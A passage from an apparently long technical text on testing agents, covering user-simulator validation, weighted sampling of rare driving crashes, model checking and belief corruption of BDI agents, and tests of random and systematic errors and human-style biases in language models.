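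Arnaud and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested the program, and they call their reading of the statements subjective. They found at least one possible bias for every dangerous situation, but this is weak evidence because there are about a hundred known biases to choose from. The same bias, neglect of probability, explains both a woman who prepared too little and a couple whose bunker saved their lives. If a bias can explain opposite decisions, modellers need to specify in advance when it produces each one.

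Some of the decisions may not have involved a bias. One man listened to the radio all day, repeatedly heard the announcer say that the station had the latest information, and concluded from the lack of a warning that his family was safe. He may simply have held a false belief for a good reason. The distinction matters to an emergency planner because better warnings would have helped this man, while a resident who ignores warnings would need something else.

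A test of the model would have to simulate a whole population and compare the proportions who leave, defend their homes or wait with what people did in a different fire. In a survey the following year, only 3% of Victorians said they would leave on a day of the highest fire danger and 15% said they would stay and defend, while the other 82% would wait and see. A simulation could try to reproduce these figures, but the survey measured intentions rather than actions.

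### Checking a simulated person

The right check depends on what the simulated person is for. Jain and Sandhu measured whether a simulator obeyed its instructions, Zhou and colleagues whether it behaved like people, and Suh and colleagues whether it trained an assistant that people preferred. A simulator can pass one check and fail another, as when it plays its assigned role perfectly but is far politer than real customers. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) uses all three kinds of check, though for the third, usefulness, it measures whether the simulator exposes an agent's weaknesses.

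Researchers usually use a language model as the judge, so they have to check its scores as well. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports how often human labels agreed with GPT-5.4 mini about which of two simulations was more faithful. They agreed 80.5% of the time when the model's scores differed by one point, and 97.4% when they differed by three or more. The comparison left out pairs that the model had scored equally, which were probably the hardest to judge. Jain and Sandhu found a different weakness when they compared their judge's verdicts with records of what the simulated users did. In 54 conversations, the user failed to carry out a required action on its device, and in 23 of these the judge found nothing wrong.

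A model can closely resemble human behaviour on average and still make a serious error. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) gives the example of a driver model that always stays close to a real driver's position but collides with another vehicle. It recommends checking first whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as a person, and only then how closely it matches the details.

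Another approach is to ask people whether they can tell a simulated person from a real one. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) proposes having participants in a driving simulator judge whether a person or a program is driving a car that cuts in. This can reveal obviously artificial behaviour, but people may accept a driver as human without knowing how often real drivers behave that way.

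Responding correctly when conditions change is a harder test for a simulator. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* describes ConvApparel, a set of 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a good or a deliberately bad assistant. The paper checks whether a simulator's statistics match people's, whether a trained classifier can tell the simulator from people, and whether the simulator reacts realistically to an unfamiliar kind of assistant. The last check is the most relevant to testing agents, because every new agent is in some way unfamiliar. It also requires whole conversations, because a simulated customer could fail as Centaur did, predicting people's next choices well but getting stuck when it had to continue from its own.

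Designers should run the final check with people whose conversations were not used to build the simulator. Otherwise, the simulator may pass even if it reproduces only the people it was built from. Designers should also report results separately for different groups of users, since a good average match can hide a poor match for speakers of one dialect.

### Looking for rare mistakes on purpose

Even a perfectly realistic simulator would rarely produce the mistakes that matter most. If one customer in a thousand makes a dangerous request, 495 realistic conversations have only a 39% chance of including at least one.

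The problem is worse in driving. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and the automated car crashes in 10% of those. Its true rate is one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, so 10,000 realistic tests have a 90% chance of showing no crash at all. A tester who instead runs 1,000 dangerous cut-ins will see about 100 crashes. To recover the true rate, the tester gives each result a weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ crash(x) × p(x) / q(x)

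Here n is the number of tests, crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes in test x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how often that situation occurs on real roads, and q(x) is how often the tester chose it. Dangerous cut-ins are 1 in 10,000 of the cut-ins on real roads but make up all of the tests, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001. Multiplying the share of tests that end in a crash, 0.1, by this weight gives one in 100,000, which is the correct rate. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million tests to produce as many crashes.

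The tester has to know in advance which situations are dangerous. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often different kinds happen, judged how hard each would be by running it with a standard model of a human driver, and chose tests using both figures. This works well if the automated car has trouble in the same situations as the model driver. But the chosen tests may never include a situation that the model driver handles easily and the car does not, such as low sun blinding a camera, so some tests should still come from ordinary traffic.

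Deliberate sampling without weights can show what an agent does when someone makes a serious mistake, but not how often the agent will fail in use. Waymo's collection of emergencies has no weights, so Kusano and colleagues don't use it to estimate a crash rate. The simulator of difficult customers has the same limitation. It shows that small talk can distract an agent from a booking, but a company can't predict how many bookings it will lose without knowing how many of its customers make small talk.

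## Testing an agent's own beliefs and decisions

A count of crashes shows how often an automated vehicle fails, but not what to repair. Suppose a delivery vehicle hits a crate after logging the lane as clear. The fault may lie in what the vehicle believed, what it inferred from its beliefs, or what it chose to do.

### One crash, three possible faults

- *A false belief.* Mud on the camera hid the crate, so the vehicle recorded that there was nothing ahead. It reasoned and drove correctly given that record.
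- *A bad inference.* The radar correctly reported a stationary object 40 metres ahead. A rule in the program treats every stationary object as a road sign, so the vehicle concluded from a true belief that the lane was clear.
- *A bad choice.* The radar picked up a faint echo, and the vehicle correctly worked out that there was a 2% chance of a crate. It then treated 2% as zero and kept its speed. If braking loses 1 and a collision loses 1,000, driving on had an expected loss of 20, so the vehicle should have braked.

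A crash can also happen without a bad inference, a bad choice or a defective sensor. If the evidence had supported only a 0.05% chance of a crate, driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.5, less than the loss from braking. If the vehicle had then hit a crate, it would have been unlucky, like the traveller with the out-of-date bus timetable.

To tell the three faults apart, the engineers need to test each stage separately, on inputs they know to be right. Repeating the drive and telling the vehicle that there is a crate ahead would not be enough, because the vehicle would probably brake whichever fault it had. Even a vehicle that treats a 2% chance as zero will stop for a crate it is certain about.

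| Suspected fault | What the engineers supply | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | A real crate at a known place on a test track | The recorded belief does not match the track |
| Bad inference | Sensor reports that they know are true | The conclusion does not follow from the reports |
| Bad choice | A conclusion with the correct probability | Another action has a higher expected utility |

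They should run all three tests even if the first one finds a fault. Cleaning the camera would prevent this crash, but the vehicle might still treat small probabilities as zero.

The second and third tests require a program, such as a BDI agent, that stores its beliefs in a form engineers can read and change. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no entry for "lane clear" to inspect or replace.

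### What a proof about choices covers

Engineers may miss the example that matters, however many they try. *Model checking* avoids this problem by checking whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) applied it to the decision-making part of BDI agents in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks the agent's actual code instead of a simplified model.

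One of their agents controls a car's speed on a motorway. They proved that it has the property

□(A accelerate → B safe)

Here □ means "at every moment", A marks the agent's latest action, and B marks something it believes. The formula means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The agent receives four yes-or-no beliefs from the rest of the car: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. Each time the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of beliefs the agent could receive next. This includes the driver accelerating and braking at once, which a broken sensor might report.

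The proof assumes that another part of the car correctly calculates whether a gap is safe. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car behind may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one second before it reacts. It needs a gap of about 41 metres to be sure of stopping in time. If a programmer left out the term that multiplies speed by reaction time, the formula would require a gap of only 1.3 metres. The car would believe a two-metre gap was safe and accelerate, and the proof would still be valid.

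Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. A proof that the car never crashes would need a model of roads, brakes and other drivers, and the assumptions in that model would be hard to find. They prefer to prove what the agent does given its beliefs, and to list separately what must be true for those beliefs to match the world.

They illustrate this with a robot searching for a person in a collapsed building, which they model as a grid of nine squares. AJPF showed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions:

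1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
2. The robot is always right about which square it is in.
3. The person stays still.

The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person might always be somewhere else when the robot arrives. Engineers can also use the list to see what to check by other means. For instance, the muddy camera breaks an assumption like the first one.

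A proof is also useful only if it establishes the right property. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) verified a simulated taxi that sometimes cannot avoid a collision. When that happens, the taxi picks a direction where the obstacle would do little damage to the taxi itself or, if there is none, one where the damage would be moderate. This is harmless in the simulation, a simple grid of fixed obstacles, but on a real street the same rule could favour hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall.

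Some of the properties that researchers verify come from existing rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), for example, describes an agent that researchers verified against the UK's Rules of the Air. The method is still in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it partly because checking the agent before it runs does not slow it down. It also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether these are the right properties to check.

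### Giving an agent false information on purpose

A proof about an agent's choices cannot show that its beliefs are true, so engineers also need to know what the agent does when its beliefs are false. They can corrupt its inputs, for example by covering the camera, to test whether the agent notices that something is wrong. They can also change a stored belief directly, but this tests only how the agent behaves once it holds the false belief.

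The cruise-control agent would fail the second kind of test. It accelerates when it is below the speed limit, believes the distance is safe and detects that the driver's feet are off the pedals. If an engineer sets "safe" to true when the car ahead is ten metres away, the agent will speed up. Its decision rules don't compare that belief with the actual gap, so the car needs a separate check that does.

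Dennis and colleagues also tested agents that control satellites. Each thruster had two fuel lines, and the agent was meant to switch lines if the pressure dropped. In simulation, a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures at chosen moments. In the laboratory, they could push the satellites off course by hand. These tests show how an agent recovers from a real fault that its sensors report correctly. A test of the agent's beliefs would instead give it false readings, either a pressure drop in a sound line or normal pressure in a broken one. The first error might make the agent abandon a good fuel line, while the second could leave it relying on a thruster that does not work.

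Engineers can also generate such tests automatically. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) describes tests in which a BDI agent simulates a human working with a robot. The testers chose which of the simulated human's beliefs to manipulate, such as whether it had become bored, and a program triggered combinations of these beliefs to produce different sequences of events. The same technique could corrupt the robot's own beliefs one or two at a time.

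A useful belief test records whether the agent corrects a false belief, how long it takes, and what it does in the meantime. A vehicle may be safe if it wrongly believes for a tenth of a second that the lane is clear, but it can crash if it doesn't correct the belief in time. The test should also include contradictory reports, since an agent whose logic tolerates contradictions may still make bad decisions while its beliefs conflict.

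### How many ways a BDI program can run

Corrupting an agent's beliefs adds to an already large number of test cases. A BDI agent usually has several plans for each goal, and when one fails it tries another. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent that can get home by train, bicycle or bus. If each plan is a single action, the agent can succeed in three ways when it never tries a second plan, and in 15 ways when it can try the others after a failure. The number grows this much because "train fails, then bus works" and "bus fails, then train works" count as different sequences.

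The number grows much faster when plans contain goals of their own. Suppose every goal has two plans. If each plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the number of ways to achieve the goal is

2s + 2fs = 2s(1 + f)

The first term counts the cases in which the first plan works, and the second term counts those in which the first plan fails and the other works. Now suppose each plan above the lowest level contains two further goals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them.

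| Levels of goals | Ways to succeed without trying again | Ways to succeed if the agent tries its other plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The program in the last row has 62 actions but can fail in about 18 trillion ways. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about seven billion paths.

Real programs are less regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a 57-goal workflow system from the carmaker Daimler. It could succeed in 294,912 ways without recovery. With recovery, the number rose to about 10^12 if each plan had one action and to 3 × 10^20 if each had four. They conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible.

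Removing an agent's ability to recover from failed actions would make it easier to test but less reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that an agent with recovery can fail to reach its goal less than 1% of the time, even if each action has a 5% chance of failing. The failing paths are hard to test because there are trillions of them and they rarely occur.

The conclusion depends on requiring a test for every path. Engineers often settle for *branch coverage*, in which the tests together take every branch of the program at least once. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) found that 141 tests are enough for the program with 62 actions. But many engineers regard branch coverage as the bare minimum, and it can miss faults that depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot's second plan may work on its own but fail if the first plan has already drained the battery.

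Winikoff compared four BDI programs with ordinary programs of the same size that had a realistic amount of error handling. By this measure, three of the BDI programs needed more tests than the ordinary ones, and one needed far fewer.

Model checking can help because different paths often lead to the same state, and the tool only has to explore from that state once. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it is still slow. Each extra sensor multiplies the combinations the tool has to try. A practical approach is to prove a few critical properties of the decision-making code, test each branch, and use belief corruption for the cases that seem most dangerous.

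### Random errors and systematic errors

A language model has no list of beliefs or plans to check, so testers usually ask it questions with known answers. Two very different kinds of error can produce the same score. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. One has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, while the other always gets the same 80% right and the rest wrong.

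| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 80% | 80% |
| Right on all five tries | 33% | 80% |
| Right by majority vote over five tries | 94% | 80% |

Repeating the questions distinguishes the two assistants, because the first becomes much more accurate when it takes a vote among its own answers and the second does not improve. On hard questions, voting can even reduce accuracy. If an assistant has only a 40% chance of being right on each try, a majority vote over five tries has a 32% chance of being right.

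The same comparison works for agents that act over many steps. On the τ-bench shop tasks described earlier, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt and about 25% of the time on eight attempts in a row at the same task. The second figure would have been only 2% if every task had been equally hard and every failure random, and 61% if every failure had been systematic. The failures were therefore probably a mixture of random and systematic, with the agent nearly always solving some tasks, nearly always failing others, and varying from one attempt to the next on the rest.

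Even a very accurate model can be inconsistent. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it has an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. A benchmark that scores one try per question would not show this inconsistency.

Repeating a question cannot show whether a model's answers depend on its wording, so testers should also use close variants of each question and report those results separately. If one score covers both repeats and variants, a low result could come from random slips, systematic errors or both.

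### Testing language models for human biases

Many tests of systematic error in language models come from experiments on people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* used 16 questions from such experiments and classified the answers as rational, human-like or neither. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as probability judgments, and six were about preferences.

One preference question comes in two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, a person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

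More advanced models answered belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On preference questions, more advanced models instead gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

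The paper suggests two explanations for this, but its experiments tested neither. Larger models may be better at identifying the statistical facts that settle a belief question, and training on people's ratings of their answers may teach models human preferences. All of these models are now old, but the results still show why a single "rationality score" can mislead, since a newer model may improve on one half of the test and move away from the rational answer on the other.

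Another difficulty is that the classic questions are famous. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities, rather than text, for other software to use. On a question like the one about Linda the bank teller, Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses. On an edited version that tested the same rule, it chose wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

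This error is entirely systematic, so asking again would never have revealed it. Of a further 15,000 responses to 30 such questions, 54% broke the rule. Familiarity with the original is one plausible explanation, but the results varied so much with wording and answer order that it may not be the only one.

A model's choices can also look steadier than the probabilities it gives to the options. When Imperatrice and colleagues described the outcomes of one decision as losses instead of gains, Jev still chose the safe option in 97% of responses, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. That shift could greatly change how software acts if it uses the probability, but would hardly affect software that reads only the choice. In another task, reversing the order of two options reduced the share of correct choices from 99.6% to 65.6%.

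Most of these tests ask the model a single question, but an assistant usually answers in the middle of a conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on the same questions with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message in which the user showed a bias. A neutral message alone made seven of the eight models more biased. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measured bias rose from 0.35 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose bias fell from 0.39 to 0.29.

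In five of the eight models, a biased message from the user produced significantly less bias than a neutral one, perhaps because the models detected an obvious bias and avoided it. A user's particular bias also did not bring out the same bias in the model. The models are not current, and one earlier message is far from a long task, but the results suggest that testers should measure bias in the setting where the model will be used.

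### Wrong values or poor pursuit of them

A model may give a bad answer because it aims at the wrong thing, or because it aims at the right thing and misses. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure the second kind of failure separately. They define a model's *rational value risk* as

risk = expected utility of rational answers − expected utility of the model's answers

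Both terms use the same utility function, so a difference between them should reflect how well the model pursues a value rather than which value it pursues.

Nobody can observe perfectly rational answers, so Qian and He used substitutes. For conversations, they took answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge compared each answer with one that people had preferred, and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In one version, the tested model was also the judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave DeepSeek's answers an average of 0.643 and its own 0.524, a difference, or risk, of 0.119, so by its own standard it could recognise better answers than it produced. With a separate judge, the risk was 0.221.

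The gap appeared in every kind of task tested. Training models on human preferences reduced it but did not remove it. Taking the most common of several answers also helped, as did longer reasoning, though with diminishing returns.

Calling the whole gap irrationality seems too strong. A chess beginner who admires a grandmaster's moves but can't find them lacks skill. The formal definition compares a model with the best version of itself, but the experiment compares a model of 8 billion parameters with one of 1.6 trillion. By the standard of bounded optimality, the small model might already be doing as well as a program of its size can. In mathematics and programming, rational answers score 1, so every wrong answer counts as irrational. The experiments do show that training a model towards the right values is not enough to make it act on them well, so developers need to separately test its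 values and how well it acts on them.

### Are human bias tests fair to machines?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi object to this whole line of testing. Language models can look irrational even when they do what their developers trained them to do, because testers measure them against a different goal. A model trained to continue human text has not failed at that task if it repeats a human mistake.

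They reply that once people use a model to make decisions, in medicine or diplomacy for instance, its answers have to meet clear criteria for that job, and developers should train it to meet them. The original goal of predicting text may explain why a model recommends the wrong dose, but it does not make the error acceptable, because the effect on the patient is the same.

The reply is convincing for beliefs. Any agent that relies on probabilities will do worse if it thinks two events together are more likely than one of them alone, whatever its task. The reply is less convincing for preferences, because the right choice depends on whom the agent works for. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) considers agents that shop for users. Such an agent uses instructions and past behaviour to infer what its user wants, and may fall back on preferences of its own that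 came from its developer.

Suppose a user dislikes losses and would pay $30 to insure a $400 phone that has a 5% chance of breaking. The expected loss is $20, so an agent that maximises expected money will refuse the insurance. An agent that buys it gives the human-like answer and serves the user better. The same purchase would be a mistake for a user who cares only about the average outcome. A test with one "rational" answer cannot distinguish these cases, so testers should first state whose preferences the agent is meant to follow.

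Human bias tests are therefore useful for finding possible faults in an agent, but they are a poor way to certify it. They cover errors that psychologists have noticed in people, and a machine may make others. An agent can also pass the well-known version of a question but fail the same problem in its daily work, as Jev did. Testing the agent on varied examples of its actual task avoids both limitations.

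### Which remedy suits which error

Once testers know whether an error is random or systematic, they can choose a suitable remedy.

| Remedy | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a vote | Usually helps | Does not help |
| Prompting | Little reason to expect a benefit | Helps with some biases and worsens others |
| Retraining | Can help if it makes right answers more likely | Can help if the training examples are varied enough |
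| Outside checks | Help | Help if the check does not share the error |

The evidence on whether prompting reduces bias is mixed. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, telling a model to think as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational, but adding further useful information to that instruction did not work. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models that chose the first option in a list 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Prompts designed to counter bias greatly reduced this effect, but similar prompts slightly lowered accuracy on questions about judgement, such as ones with a misleading number.

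A simpler method for order effects is to ask the question in both orders and accept the answer only if it stays the same. This works because the tester knows which irrelevant detail to vary. It would not have caught Jev's error on the edited question, because the answer was wrong in both orders.

Huang and colleagues also subtracted a pattern associated with a bias from the models' internal activity as they ran. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It barely affected Llama's other abilities, but when it targeted judgement biases in Qwen, performance on other tasks fell by up to 19 percentage points. Retraining carries a similar risk, so developers should repeat their general tests afterwards. They should also keep some reworded questions out of the training data for testing, because a model that has seen only the famous version of a question may learn its answer without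 learning the rule.

When one option is known to include another, a simple outside program can reject any answer that ranks the narrower option as more likely. Where no exact rule exists, the judge is often another language model, whose own biases can affect its verdicts. Qian and He point out that asking a judge for more verdicts makes the average more precise but leaves any bias in the judge unchanged.

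The same is true of the delivery vehicle's sensors. Suppose the camera misses 2% of crates and the radar misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss a crate only 0.1% of the time. But if heavy rain blinds both sensors on 1% of trips, the vehicle can't detect a crate on at least 1% of trips, however many readings it takes. On those trips, it needs to slow down after detecting that its sensors are unreliable.
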